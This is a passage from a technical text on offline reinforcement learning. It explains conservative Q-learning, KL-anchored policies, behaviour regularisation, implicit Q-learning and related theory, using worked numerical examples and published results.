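The choice of μ matters more than you would expect from the tabular formula. Suppose μ follows the learner's latest choice exactly. Once C's estimated value has fallen, the learner switches to A, and so does μ. In the next round C's ratio is zero and its value rises to 0.80 + α, so the learner goes back to C.

Kumar and colleagues avoid such jumps by letting μ spread over several actions. They choose the μ that maximises the average Q-value plus its own entropy, H(μ) = −Σ μ(a) log μ(a), which is larger the more evenly μ spreads. Setting the derivative of Σ μ(a)Q(a) + H(μ) to zero, with the probabilities constrained to sum to 1, gives

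μ(a) = exp(Q(a)) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(Q(a)).

Since log μ(a) = Q(a) − log Z, the quantity being maximised equals log Z. The loss becomes

α · E_D[ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)) − E_π_b[Q(s,a)] ] + ½ · (Bellman error).

The log-sum-exp is a smooth version of the maximum. Its derivative with respect to Q(a) is μ(a), so the tabular solution keeps its form, except that μ now depends on the solution. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) summarises the net effect as a penalty on actions that appear less often in the data than their softmax probability μ(a).

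In the three-action example, μ starts at about 0.32 for A, 0.30 for B and 0.38 for C. Because C gets less than half the weight, α has to reach about 0.003, rather than 0.001, before A overtakes C. The result also depends on the scale of the rewards. If the same rewards were rescaled to run from 0 to 100, μ would start almost wholly on C. These values of α suit a tiny problem. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, practical implementations often use a fixed α between 1 and 10 or adjust it during training.

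A third theorem covers the full algorithm, in which the policy changes during training. The estimate stays below the policy's true value if the policy remains close to the softmax of the current Q-values. Kumar and colleagues therefore train the policy network at a tenth of the Q-network's learning rate.

With continuous actions, the sum becomes an integral, which the implementation estimates from ten random actions and ten from the current policy. This estimate is noisy when there are many motors to control. A second variant, CQL(ρ), reduces the noise by replacing the entropy with a KL divergence from the previous policy. On a task where a 24-joint robot hand turns a pen, with data from human demonstrations, CQL(ρ) scored 55.8 and the log-sum-exp version scored 37.5. An expert scores 100 on this scale. In a medium-sized maze, however, CQL(ρ) scored only 4.6, compared with 61.2 for the log-sum-exp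 version.

### The chi-squared identity

The second theorem's deduction, E_π(π/π_b − 1), is a standard measure of distance between two distributions. Writing out the average gives

Σ π(a)( π(a)/π_b(a) − 1 ) = Σ π(a)²/π_b(a) − 1 = Σ ( π(a) − π_b(a) )² / π_b(a).

The last expression is Pearson's chi-squared divergence of π from π_b. It is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. If the behaviour policy takes two actions with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the learned policy reverses them, the divergence is 0.64/0.9 + 0.64/0.1 = 7.11.

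Kumar and colleagues prove that, in a table, choosing the policy with the highest CQL value is the same as maximising

return in the empirical model − α/(1 − γ) · (average chi-squared divergence from π_b).

The empirical model is the decision problem with the transition frequencies and average rewards found in the data, and the average is over the states that the policy visits in this model. Tabular CQL is therefore a form of both behaviour regularisation and pessimism, although the CQL paper presents it as free of any policy constraint. The penalty affects the policy through the Q-values, and applying it does not require an estimate of π_b.

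Chi-squared and KL divergence treat rare actions very differently, as the three-action dataset illustrates.

| Policy | KL from π_b | Chi-squared from π_b |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Always B | 2.35 | 9.5 |
| Always C | 5.30 | 199 |
| 90% A, 5% B, 5% C | 0.08 | 0.43 |

The mixed policy is closer to the data than always taking A when measured by KL divergence, but about four times as far away when measured by chi-squared divergence. With α = 0.01, the policy that maximises the penalised objective takes A about 94 per cent of the time, C about 6 per cent and B never. It loses 0.017 compared with always taking A, while the greedy learner loses 0.30.

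The identity leads to a safe-improvement guarantee. With high probability, the learned policy underperforms the behaviour policy by at most a sampling-error term minus the improvement in the empirical model. That improvement is at least α/(1 − γ) times the average divergence. The sampling-error term shrinks as 1/√n but grows with the square of the horizon.

Pessimistic value iteration has a stronger guarantee, since it does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well. The penalised objective gives CQL a similar guarantee, but with an additional gap of α/(1 − γ) times the other policy's divergence. If the reversed policy in the two-action example were the best one, this gap would be 7.11 with α = 0.01 and γ = 0.99. More data would not reduce it unless α also fell. Kumar and colleagues note that a larger dataset permits a smaller α, so a user who keeps α fixed as the data grow gives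 up return for no statistical reason.

### What neural networks change

Lowering C's Q-value in a table leaves the other values unchanged, but a neural network computes every Q-value from the same parameters. A training step that lowers one value therefore also changes others, by amounts that depend on how similarly the network represents the actions.

Suppose the network must give B and C the same value. Together they make up 10 per cent of the records, with an average reward of 0.5625. If μ always takes C, the loss is minimised when both have the value 0.5625 − 9α. C's deduction drops from 199α to 9α. B gets the same 9α deduction, whereas the tabular loss would have raised its value by α. The value of an unrecorded action might fall a lot or hardly change, depending on which recorded actions resemble it.

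Kumar and colleagues extend the lower bound to linear models, where α must also be large enough to offset the error from values the model cannot represent. The bound then holds on average over the recorded states rather than in each one. For neural networks, they analyse a single small training step under an approximation suited to very wide networks, and leave a rigorous treatment of deep networks to future work. None of these results shows how far the value of an unseen action falls.

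The evidence that CQL lowers values enough in practice is experimental. Kumar and colleagues compared predicted values with the returns that policies earned on three datasets for Hopper, the one-legged robot. The datasets came from a half-trained policy (medium), a mixture of policies (mixed), and medium and expert policies together. A positive difference (predicted value minus return) means overestimation.

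| Method | Medium | Mixed | Medium and expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | −7 | −11 | −43 |
| CQL without the raising term | −157 | −23 | −151 |
| Lowest of 20 Q-networks | 885,000 | 2,470 | 24,050 |
| BEAR, a policy constraint | 4 | 1,399 | 66 |

CQL underestimated values on all three, and the raising term kept the underestimates small, as the theory predicts. Removing that term also lowered the average return on the medium dataset from 1,866 to 1,028.

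A comparison with BEAR bears on whether constraining the policy is enough by itself. BEAR keeps the policy close to the data but does not constrain the Q-values of other actions. During training, Kumar and colleagues subtracted the Q-value of the recorded actions from the highest Q-value among randomly sampled actions. On expert Hopper data, this difference was positive under BEAR and grew throughout training, and the policy eventually got worse. Under CQL, the difference was generally negative and the policy did not deteriorate. This is the best empirical argument for acting on the Q-values directly, although it is based on only two Hopper datasets and a comparison with one other method.

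### Excess conservatism on mixed data

Datasets often mix a little good behaviour with a lot of bad. Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2021) tested CQL on such mixtures in *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They built datasets of a million records for two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and the two-legged Walker2d, with 50 to 90 per cent of the records from a random policy and the rest from an expert one. CQL's score fell on both robots as the random share rose.

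The chi-squared identity suggests a reason. Suppose the expert always takes one action that the random policy almost never takes. A policy that copies the expert has a divergence of 1 if half the records in a state come from the expert, and 9 if a tenth do. The deduction grows ninefold, even though the dataset still has 100,000 expert records, enough for a count-based penalty to be small.

The experiment does not establish this explanation, because the number of expert records also fell, from 500,000 to 100,000. The expert may also spend most of its time in states that the random policy never reaches, where the expert's share of the records is close to 1 and the deduction is small. CQL also did well on mixtures by the standards of 2020, scoring between 91 and 111 in the original experiments on three random-and-expert datasets where no earlier offline method exceeded 31.

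The results of Zhang and colleagues' own method are better evidence that CQL left useful information in the data unused. Their method groups similar records into clusters and samples the small clusters more often. It also gives rare records more weight in the loss and multiplies the raising term by 1 + δ, where δ is a constant that loosens the bound. On the same HalfCheetah and Walker2d mixtures, its score declined much more slowly than CQL's as the random share rose. On Hopper, the two scored about the same until the random share reached 90 per cent, where the new method scored slightly higher.

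The two methods also differ on D4RL, a public collection of offline datasets. In the table, the replay datasets contain all the data collected while training a policy to the medium level. The CQL scores come from the 2020 paper.

| Dataset | CQL | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 58.0 | 96.8 |
| Hopper, medium replay | 48.6 | 65.2 |
| Walker2d, medium replay | 26.7 | 46.2 |
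| HalfCheetah, medium | 44.4 | 51.4 |
| Walker2d, expert | 153.9 | 108.3 |

The gains are on data from weaker policies, where a good learner has most reason to depart from the data. But the method makes three changes at once, and in the tabular solution only the resampling changes the ratio μ/π_b. There, δ raises the value of every action in a state by the same αδ, which leaves their order unchanged, and the weights cancel out. If these two changes help, they must do so through later states or the network's shared parameters. Loosening also has a limit, since Zhang and colleagues found that with a large δ the Q-values grew without bound and the return fell towards zero.

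### Variants that limit the penalty

If the Q-values of every action in a state are too low by the same amount, the learner still picks the best action. Their absolute level matters when the learner goes online and sees real rewards. *Cal-QL* (Nakamoto, Zhai et al., 2023) studied the move from offline to online training with a simulated robot arm that picks up objects. CQL learned a reasonable policy offline, but its Q-values were far below the true returns. When online training began, actions worse than the learned policy's earned more than those low estimates, so they looked like improvements. The policy got worse and recovered only as the Q-values rose to a realistic scale.

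Cal-QL changes only the term that lowers Q-values. It replaces Q(s,a) in that term with the larger of Q(s,a) and the behaviour policy's value in that state, which it estimates from recorded returns. Once an action's Q-value has fallen to the behaviour policy's value, the loss stops lowering it. In the three-action example, the behaviour policy's average reward is 0.596. If μ always takes C, an α of just over 0.001 is enough to lower C to that value. C then settles at 0.596 and A at about 0.601, so the learner chooses A and neither value is absurd. A larger α would leave C at 0.596 but would still raise A by α.

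Across 11 tasks, including mazes, kitchen manipulation and a robot hand, CQL's average score rose from 42 to 71 during online training, while Cal-QL's rose from 44 to 90. Average regret, the shortfall over the whole online period on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.41 for CQL and 0.22 for Cal-QL. The similar starting scores suggest that CQL's low values had done little harm offline. When CQL's penalty was removed at the start of online training, the average score fell from 42 to 29. Cal-QL helped most on narrow datasets. On a maze dataset with broad coverage, the floor almost never took effect and the two methods performed alike.

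Another criticism is that the penalty distorts the ranking of actions as well as their values. Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2022) argue in *Mildly Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that CQL makes values drop sharply at the edge of the data, which prevents the network from generalising to nearby actions that might be good. Their method, MCQ, gives an unrecorded action a target just below the value of the best recorded action in the same state. This keeps the unrecorded action from being preferred while letting its value stay high. In the tabular setting, the resulting policy is at least as good as the behaviour policy, whereas CQL's guarantee allows a shortfall.

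That definition protects only against actions with no records. C has five, so MCQ in its exact form would leave C at 0.80 and the learner would still choose it. The practical algorithm instead fits a model of the behaviour policy, draws N actions from it and uses the highest of their Q-values as the target for actions that the learned policy proposes. With N = 10, C would appear in about 5 per cent of the sets of ten, and the target for C would be about 0.61, still slightly above A's value.

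MCQ also reintroduces the behaviour model that CQL had made unnecessary, and its guarantee depends on that model's accuracy. If the model's probabilities differ from the true ones by a total variation distance of 0.01, N is 10, γ is 0.99 and rewards are at most 1, the target can exceed the best recorded value by up to 18, while the whole range of values is only 100. Lyu and colleagues nevertheless report that MCQ beat recent methods on most of D4RL's simulated robot tasks, especially on data from non-experts, and that it worked well over a wide range of N.

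More recent work changes the backup instead of the penalty. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, combine conservative training with an older multi-step rule. The rule uses rewards from several recorded steps, so it depends less on the estimated value of the next state. The resulting values lie closer to those of the behaviour policy, and this closeness acts as a mild penalty for leaving the data. They claim that the method reduces excess pessimism, produces a policy at least as good as the behaviour policy, and consistently outperforms single-step methods on D4RL. *ANCHOR* (2026), which addresses the move from offline to online training, keeps the CQL loss for the Q-values and adds a KL anchor.

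## Penalising the policy for leaving the data

Confidence bounds and conservative Q-learning both change the values that the learner compares. KL anchoring, in its simplest form, leaves the estimated values as they are and charges the policy for moving away from a reference policy. The learner maximises

Σ π(a) r(a) − (1/η) · Σ π(a) log( π(a)/π_ref(a) ),

where r(a) is the estimated reward and the second sum is the KL divergence of π from π_ref. A small η makes the charge heavy and holds the policy close to the reference. The learner doesn't need an uncertainty estimate for any action, and when the reference is the behaviour policy there is an exact limit on how far an overestimate can mislead it.

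### The optimum and its limit

Setting the derivative with respect to π(a) to zero, with a multiplier λ that keeps the probabilities summing to 1, gives

r(a) − (1/η)( log( π(a)/π_ref(a) ) + 1 ) − λ = 0.

Only r(a) and the logarithm differ between actions, so the solution is

π*(a) = π_ref(a) · exp(η r(a)) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(a) exp(η r(a)).

The anchored policy π* is the reference with each probability multiplied by an exponential of the reward, then rescaled. In terms of π*, the score of any policy π under the objective is (log Z − KL(π from π*))/η. A KL divergence is zero only when the two policies are identical, so π* is the only optimum, and its score is log Z/η. Hao, Jiang and Qiu (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization*, call this the Gibbs variational identity and apply it at every step of a multi-step problem, with Q-values in place of rewards.

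The ratio π*(a)/π_ref(a) equals exp(η r(a))/Z. Its numerator is at most exp(η r_max). Z is an average of such exponentials, so it is at least exp(η r_min). Therefore

π*(a)/π_ref(a) ≤ exp( η (r_max − r_min) ).

If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and η is 2, no action can become more than 7.4 times as likely as it was under the reference policy. When the behaviour policy is the reference, an action that makes up 0.5 per cent of the data is chosen at most 3.7 per cent of the time, however high the rewards in its few records. By the same argument, no action can become more than 7.4 times less likely.

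### The three-action example with an anchor

In the three-action dataset, C has a higher observed mean than A (0.80 compared with 0.60), but C's true value is only 0.30. The anchored policy depends on η as follows.

| η | A | B | C | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour policy | 90.0% | 9.5% | 0.5% | 0.594 |
| 2 | 90.6% | 8.7% | 0.8% | 0.593 |
| 10 | 90.5% | 5.8% | 3.7% | 0.586 |
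| 50 | 0.8% | 0.0% | 99.2% | 0.302 |

At η = 2 or 10, the policy avoids nearly all of the greedy learner's loss of 0.30. It also responds gradually to errors. If C's observed mean had been 0.90 instead of 0.80, the odds of choosing C over A at η = 2 would have risen by a factor of only 1.22.

At η = 50 the penalty is too weak to stop the policy from preferring C to A. A policy that always takes an action with a share p of the data has a KL divergence of ln(1/p), so its penalty is ln(1/p)/η. For C the penalty is 5.30/50, or about 0.11, which is less than C's apparent advantage of 0.20 over A. C overtakes A once η passes 26.

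### When most of the data are bad

The limit on each probability also slows the learner down when it should move. Suppose 90 per cent of the records take an action worth 0.2 and 10 per cent take one worth 0.8, and the estimates are accurate. At η = 2 the better action gets

0.1 · exp(1.6) / ( 0.1 · exp(1.6) + 0.9 · exp(0.4) ) = 0.27,

so the anchored policy takes it only 27 per cent of the time and earns 0.36 on average. With 1,000 records and δ = 0.1, the Hoeffding lower bounds are about 0.15 for the common action and 0.66 for the rare one. A learner that uses them picks the better action every time and earns 0.8.

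A larger η would fix this. At η = 11, the policy takes the better action 99 per cent of the time, and in the three-action example it still takes C less than 5 per cent of the time, so one setting can work for both datasets. But the anchor, like the deduction in conservative Q-learning, depends on the actions' shares of the data and not on the number of records. With a million records, the better action would still get 27 per cent at η = 2. The user therefore has to raise η as the evidence improves, and choosing η is one of the method's main practical difficulties.

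### A penalty in the policy loss or in the value target

In problems with several steps, the learner can apply the penalty in two places. Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019), in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, built a framework called BRAC (behaviour-regularised actor-critic) to compare them. An actor-critic method trains one network, the critic, to estimate Q-values and another, the actor, to choose actions. Under policy regularisation, only the actor pays. It maximises

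E_π[Q(s,a)] − (1/η) · KL(s),

where KL(s) is the divergence in state s, and the critic learns ordinary Q-values. Under a value penalty, the critic's target includes the charge as well:

target = r + γ · ( Q(s′,a′) − (1/η) · KL(s′) ), with a′ drawn from π.

The critic then lowers the value of any path that would require large departures from the data later. This version optimises the full objective, reward minus KL at every step, while policy regularisation penalises only the divergence in the current state.

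Suppose again that the three actions are available in a late state s′, whose correct value is 0.60. At η = 10, policy regularisation passes back 0.605 and the value penalty 0.599. At η = 50, where both policies almost always take C, they pass back 0.80 and 0.69 respectively. The value penalty therefore limits how much of the error reaches earlier states, even when the policy chooses the wrong action.

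In their experiments on four simulated robots, Wu and colleagues found that the value penalty did slightly better than policy regularisation in most cases. *FOCAL* (2020) applied BRAC to learning across many tasks. However, on complex tasks such as a four-legged robot, it found that the value penalty converged only at a very high strength and produced enormous negative Q-values, whereas policy regularisation kept the Q-values close to the true returns. This can be explained by the value penalty accumulating over future steps. With γ at 0.99, a penalty of 1 at every step lowers a Q-value by 100.

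Accumulation also weakens the limit on probabilities, which now depends on the range of Q-values. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, Q-values can range from 0 to 100. At η = 2 the limit is then exp(200), which is too large to have any practical effect. Restoring the factor of 7.4 would require η = 0.02.

An anchor on the actor also doesn't guarantee that the critic stays accurate. *BRAC+* (2021) proves that Q-values can diverge under mild assumptions even when the policy update includes behaviour regularisation, so it adds a gradient penalty to the critic's loss. Most anchored methods also include some pessimism. BRAC uses the lower of two Q-networks' estimates in its target, and Wu and colleagues report that the method sometimes failed to learn a good policy with a single network. Results from the strongest practical versions of anchoring therefore don't isolate the effect of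 the anchor.

### TD3+BC and squared distance

KL requires the probability of each action under the behaviour policy, which the learner usually has to estimate by fitting a copy of that policy to the data. Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, dispensed with the copy. They started from TD3, an online actor-critic algorithm whose policy gives a single action for each state, and added a behaviour-cloning (BC) term to the actor's objective:

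λ · Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²,

where a is the recorded action. Apart from rescaling the state measurements, this is the whole change. The squared distance is closely related to KL. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ, the KL divergence is the squared distance between their means divided by 2σ².

Q-values can be in the thousands, while the squared distance is at most 4 for a motor command between −1 and 1. Fujimoto and Gu therefore divide the Q-values by their average size, setting λ = 2.5 / mean|Q|. Multiplying all rewards by ten then leaves the balance between the two terms unchanged, but adding a constant to all rewards still alters it, because this changes the average size of the Q-values without changing the differences between actions.

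They point out that there is no fundamental reason to prefer one measure of distance to another. The BRAC experiments support this, since KL, the Wasserstein distance and a kernel-based measure all performed about equally well once Wu and colleagues tuned each one. *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes TD3+BC as the case of BRAC in which the actor's penalty is a squared error. BRAC can also include such a penalty in the critic's target, where it measures the distance between the policy's next action and the recorded next action.

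TD3 also takes the lower of two Q-estimates. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains that this reduces overestimation before the cloning term restricts the actor. But without the cloning term, the algorithm performed well only on some of the datasets from random policies.

Squared distance fails when the data contain several distinct good actions. Suppose a robot must go round an obstacle, and half the records steer fully left (−1) and half fully right (+1). The average squared distance to the recorded actions is 2 for steering fully left or fully right, but only 1 for steering straight ahead (0). The penalty therefore pulls the policy towards steering straight ahead, which hits the obstacle and never appears in the data.

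### Weighting the recorded actions

The learner can also build the anchored optimum out of the records themselves. Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, begin with a limit on the average KL divergence instead of a charge. The multiplier for that limit plays the part of 1/η, and the solution has the same exponential form. They then fit a policy network to the solution by minimising the divergence of π* from the network's policy. Because π* is the data distribution times a weight, this is equivalent to maximising

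the average over the records of exp(η A(s,a)) · log π(a|s).

The advantage A(s,a) is the return of the recorded action minus the average return in that state. The method imitates the data but gives more weight to better actions. It has no separate KL term and needs no model of the behaviour policy, since the records are samples from that policy.

In the three-action example at η = 10, each record of A has a weight of 1.04, each record of B 0.63 and each record of C 7.7. The five records of C have a combined weight of about 38 out of a total of 1,033, which gives C the same 3.7 per cent as before.

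Subtracting the average return makes no difference to the exact solution, because Z cancels it within each state. It matters in training because the loss leaves Z out. Without the subtraction, states with high returns would have exponentially larger weights than states with low ones. Peng and colleagues found the subtraction crucial in their experiments. They also cap the weights, since very large ones can make the gradients explode. The cap also keeps the policy closer to the data. At η = 50, a record of C would have a weight of about 27,000. With a cap of 20, C would get about 8 per cent of the choices instead of 99 per cent.

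The same derivation works when the policy is a language model. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), which trains models to ask for missing information in conversation, treats the prompt as the state and the response as the action. It notes that direct preference optimisation, a common way to fine-tune language models on human preferences, starts from this closed form.

Peng and colleagues compute advantages from recorded returns, so the advantages measure how good an action is if the older policies choose the actions that follow. *AWAC* (Nair, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) replaced those returns with a critic that estimates the current policy's Q-values by bootstrapping. The aim was to continue training online, where methods with a fitted behaviour model improved slowly. On HalfCheetah, starting from 15 expert demonstrations and 100 weaker runs, the behaviour model fitted the data worse as new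 experience arrived. Because the policy had to stay close to this inaccurate model, the constraint became too conservative. AWAC avoids this problem by weighting the recorded actions by their advantages, which doesn't require a behaviour model.

### Implicit Q-learning

AWAC's critic still evaluates actions drawn from the current policy, some of which may be absent from the data. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) removed this step. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) estimates the value of the best recorded actions without evaluating any unrecorded ones.

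It does so with an expectile, a version of the mean that weights errors unequally. IQL trains a state-value network V by minimising

|τ − 1(u < 0)| · u², with u = Q(s,a) − V(s),

over recorded actions, where 1(u < 0) is 1 if u is negative and 0 otherwise. At τ = 0.5 this is ordinary regression, and V is the average value of the recorded actions. At τ = 0.9, errors from actions better than V weigh nine times as much as errors from worse ones, so V moves towards the best action. In the example with actions worth 0.2 and 0.8, the mean is 0.26 and the 0.9 expectile is 0.50.

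A separate Q-network learns from the target r + γV(s′). Kostrikov and colleagues keep the networks separate so that the learner doesn't credit an action for a lucky outcome. Suppose an action pays 100 or 0 depending on a coin toss. Its value is 50, but the 0.9 expectile of its outcomes is 90. With two networks, Q averages over the coin toss, and the optimistic expectile applies only to the choice between actions.

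As τ approaches 1, V approaches the highest value among the actions that the behaviour policy takes with positive probability. This result assumes exact action values. When values are estimated from small samples, an action that appears in the data can still have a misleading estimate. In the three-action example, V is 0.604 at τ = 0.9, very close to the correct 0.60, but rises to 0.66 at τ = 0.99 and 0.77 at τ = 0.999, because C appears in the data, though in only five records. A moderate τ, much like a moderate η, limits C's influence because C makes up a small share of the records.

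IQL then extracts a policy by advantage-weighted regression, which introduces the implicit KL anchor. The values don't depend on this policy, so its errors cannot affect the targets. Kostrikov and colleagues contrast IQL with simpler methods that learn the behaviour policy's values and use them to improve the policy once. Those methods do well on simulated running but very poorly on mazes, where the learner has to join parts of several unsuccessful paths into a successful one. IQL can join them because each backup carries the value of a good recorded action one step further back. Its loss also uses the lower of two Q-networks' estimates, so it too is slightly pessimistic.

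### Density and support

A KL penalty depends on how often each action appears in the data. Kumar and colleagues, who introduced BEAR, argued that the constraint should depend only on whether an action appears often enough to be evaluated. If the behaviour policy is nearly uniform, a policy that must match its probabilities will act almost at random, even when the data are sufficient to learn a much better one. They proposed constraining the policy to the support of the data instead, so that it can assign any probability to actions whose probability under the behaviour policy is at least ε, and must assign zero to the rest.

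With ε at 1 per cent, this rule works in both small examples. It excludes C, so the learner takes A, and it allows the action worth 0.8, which the learner then takes every time. Kumar and colleagues bound the loss by a sum of two terms. The first grows as the allowed policies move away from the data, and the second is how much is lost by excluding the best policy. Raising ε reduces the first term and increases the second. The result still depends on the choice of ε, since the rule allows C again if ε is below 0.5 per cent.

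For continuous actions, the behaviour policy's probabilities are unknown, so BEAR approximates the rule. It draws a few actions from the policy and a few from the data, then compares them using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance that needs only samples. In simulations with small samples, the MMD to the data was close to the MMD to a uniform distribution over the same support, so Kumar and colleagues considered the MMD suitable. *Uncertainty Weighted Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) objects that this justification is largely empirical and reports unstable values on some narrow datasets.

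The evidence that support matching helps in practice is mixed. Kumar and colleagues replaced MMD with KL on data of medium quality and got worse results, even after tuning the KL version by hand. Wu and colleagues tuned both and found no consistent difference, and they warn that reusing MMD's settings for KL makes KL look worse than it is. They also found that BEAR's policy almost never satisfied its constraint at the recommended threshold. The weight on the penalty kept growing, so BEAR behaved like a method with a heavy fixed penalty. Divergences designed to match support brought no clear benefit either.

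Wu and colleagues suspect that in robot data, noise in the behaviour policy produces more variety in the states visited than in the actions taken in any one state. If so, matching density would differ little from matching support. They expect the distinction to matter more in problems with few states or a single step, such as the example with actions worth 0.2 and 0.8.

### When the reference is not the behaviour policy

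The limit on probabilities keeps the policy near the data only if the reference is near the data. If the reference is uniform over the three actions, the anchored policy takes C 44 per cent of the time at η = 2, compared with 0.8 per cent when the reference is the behaviour policy. Lowering η cannot reduce the probability of C below 33 per cent.

Soft actor-critic, whose values diverged on expert running data, is close to this case. It rewards the policy for high entropy, which is the same, up to a constant, as penalising its KL divergence from a uniform reference.

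Hao and colleagues state that the data must cover the optimum π*, which gives positive probability to exactly the actions that the reference does. If the reference produced the data, the data-collecting policy covers π* automatically, although the coverage coefficient may be large. Otherwise, the data must cover every action the reference might take in the states that π* visits, whatever the value of η.

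A separate reference can also help. In the example with actions worth 0.2 and 0.8, a reference that chooses each action half the time raises the better action's share at η = 2 from 27 to 77 per cent. The 1,000 records cover both actions well, so moving further from the behaviour policy does no harm. A reference is most useful when it is better than the behaviour policy and the data still cover the actions it takes.

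In practice the two policies differ even when the user intends them to be the same, because the KL penalty is computed against a model fitted to the data. If that model is a single normal distribution, fitting it to the steering data, with actions at −1 and +1, puts its peak at 0. The penalty then does not discourage the action 0, which causes the collision.

### Flow and diffusion policies

Much recent work therefore improves the model of the behaviour policy. Diffusion policies turn random noise into an action over many denoising steps and can represent several separate groups of good actions. But *Fast and Highly Expressive Policy Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that training the actor is slow because gradients must pass back through every step. Its method keeps the behaviour-regularised actor-critic framework but generates each action in a single step.

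Several such methods are based on flow matching. *Towards Efficient and Expressive Offline RL via Flow-Anchored Noise-conditioned Q-Learning* (2026) describes the usual procedure. Noise ε and a recorded action a are mixed as (1 − t)ε + ta, for a random t between 0 and 1, and a network is trained to predict the direction a − ε from the mixture. The policy generates an action by starting from noise and following the predicted directions in small steps.

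*Flow Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites earlier evidence that it is hard to train a multi-step flow policy stably against a critic. Flow Q-learning (FQL) avoids this by training a separate one-step policy to raise the Q-value while staying close to the flow model. Im, Kolobov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Policy Steering through One-Step Flow Policies*, write the loss for a version that outputs short sequences of actions as

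−Q(s, π(s,z)) + α · ( π(s,z) − π_b(s,z) )²,

where z is the noise, π_b is the flow model of the data and α is the weight of the anchor. This resembles TD3+BC, but it compares the two policies' outputs for the same noise. In the steering example, noise that the flow model turns into "left" anchors the new policy to left, and noise that it turns into "right" anchors it to right. Nothing pulls the policy towards the obstacle.

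The squared term is an upper bound on a squared Wasserstein distance, which measures how far actions have moved rather than how improbable they have become. The penalty for a motor command 0.1 away from the data is only 0.01α, even if that command was never recorded. A KL penalty would be infinite for an action with no probability under the reference. The distance-based penalty therefore relies on the critic being accurate close to the data.

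Other work from 2026 changes how the anchor works. The flow-anchored method regularises both the actor and the critic without running the flow to generate sample actions, which shortens training. Im and colleagues remove the weight α. They train a generative model on the data and a second network that outputs the noise z fed into that model. The second network is trained only to maximise the Q-value, and every action comes from the generative model. They restrict z to a sphere of radius √d, where d is the number of noise dimensions, because standard Gaussian noise lies close to that sphere. Without the restriction, the second network could output extreme values of z, which the generative model might turn into actions unlike any in the data.

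This design works like a support constraint, since the actor can choose a rare action as often as a common one. The actor could take the action worth 0.8 every time. But the design has no equivalent of ε. A generator that reproduced the three-action data exactly would map 0.5 per cent of its noise to C, and an actor trained on the observed means would always choose that noise.

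## Proofs that KL regularisation can replace pessimism

Most practical anchored methods also include some pessimism, such as taking the lower of two Q-estimates. In 2025 and 2026, several groups of theorists argued that an anchored learner doesn't need it. Their learner estimates the rewards from the data, without subtracting anything for uncertainty, then computes the policy that would be optimal for the anchored objective if those estimates were exact. Statisticians call this policy the plug-in estimator.

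The greedy learner that chose action C is also a plug-in estimator, but its objective has no KL regularisation, and it can fail however large the dataset is. According to the new proofs, adding KL regularisation rules out this failure if the data meet certain conditions.

The proofs measure a policy's failure by its regularised suboptimality, which is how far its expected reward minus the KL penalty falls below the highest achievable value. In the earlier example with actions worth 0.2 and 0.8, the exact anchored policy at η = 2 has zero regularised suboptimality, even though its expected reward is only 0.36.

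### Why the loss depends on the squared error

Let π* be the anchored optimum for the true rewards r, and π̂ the anchored optimum for the estimates r̂. By the Gibbs variational identity from the previous section, the regularised suboptimality of π̂ is exactly

KL(π̂ from π*) / η.

Both policies are the reference multiplied by an exponential of η times the rewards, so they differ only because of the errors e(a) = r̂(a) − r(a). Zhang, Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Pessimism*, use a standard result for policies of this form: the KL divergence is at most half the square of the largest difference between their exponents. If the largest error is ε, the exponents differ by at most ηε, and so

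regularised suboptimality ≤ (1/η) · ½(ηε)² = (η/2) · ε².

With η = 2 and ε = 0.1, the loss is at most 0.01. A greedy learner with the same errors can lose up to 0.2 in reward, because it may underrate the best action by 0.1 and overrate another by 0.1. If the errors shrink to 0.01, the two bounds become 0.0001 and 0.02.

The square comes from a variance. Let π_t be the policy that results when only a fraction t of each error is added to the true rewards, so that π_0 is π* and π_1 is π̂. Then

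KL(π̂ from π*) = η² · ∫ t · Var_t(e) dt, for t from 0 to 1,

where Var_t(e) is the variance of the error over the actions that π_t takes. Errors between −ε and ε have a variance of at most ε², and the integral of t is ½, which gives the bound. The formula also shows that overrating every action by the same amount does no harm, since the variance is then zero.

### From squared errors to a 1/n rate

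The average of n rewards typically differs from the true mean by an error proportional to 1/√n. A loss proportional to the error therefore falls as 1/√n, while a loss proportional to the squared error falls as 1/n. Cutting the loss to a tenth takes 100 times as much data in the first case and ten times as much in the second. The guarantee for lower confidence bounds on plain reward, 2b(a*), falls as 1/√n.

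However, the largest error depends on the action with the fewest records. If rewards in the three-action dataset are either 0 or 1, the standard error is about 0.016 for action A and 0.20 for action C. An action with no records can have an error of 1 however large the dataset grows. The bound (η/2)ε² is therefore often too weak to be useful on its own. Action C's error is 0.50, so the bound at η = 2 is 0.25. The actual regularised loss is about 0.0014, because the anchored policy takes C less than 1 per cent of the time.

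The proofs for one-step problems use an average error instead of the largest error. The variance Var_t(e) is at most the average of e² over the actions π_t takes, so errors on actions that π_t rarely takes add little. Least-squares estimation controls a similar average over the data. In the tabular case, an action with N(a) records has expected squared error σ²/N(a), where σ² is the variance of its rewards. That action makes up N(a)/n of the data, so it contributes σ²/n to the average, however rare it is. For a finite class of M candidate reward functions that includes the true one, the average squared error is of order log(M/δ)/n with probability at least 1 − δ.

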